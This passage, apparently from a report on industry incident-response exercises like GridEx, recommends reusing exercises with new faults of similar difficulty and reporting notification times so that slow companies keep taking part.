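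Repeating part of the test would help to show progress, as it would in GridEx, but each exercise should use a different fault of similar difficulty. If the organisers reused the payment fault, players might notify others faster only because they remembered the answer. The organisers could publish the median and range of the notification times and give each company its own result privately, so that slow companies would have less reason to skip the next exercise.
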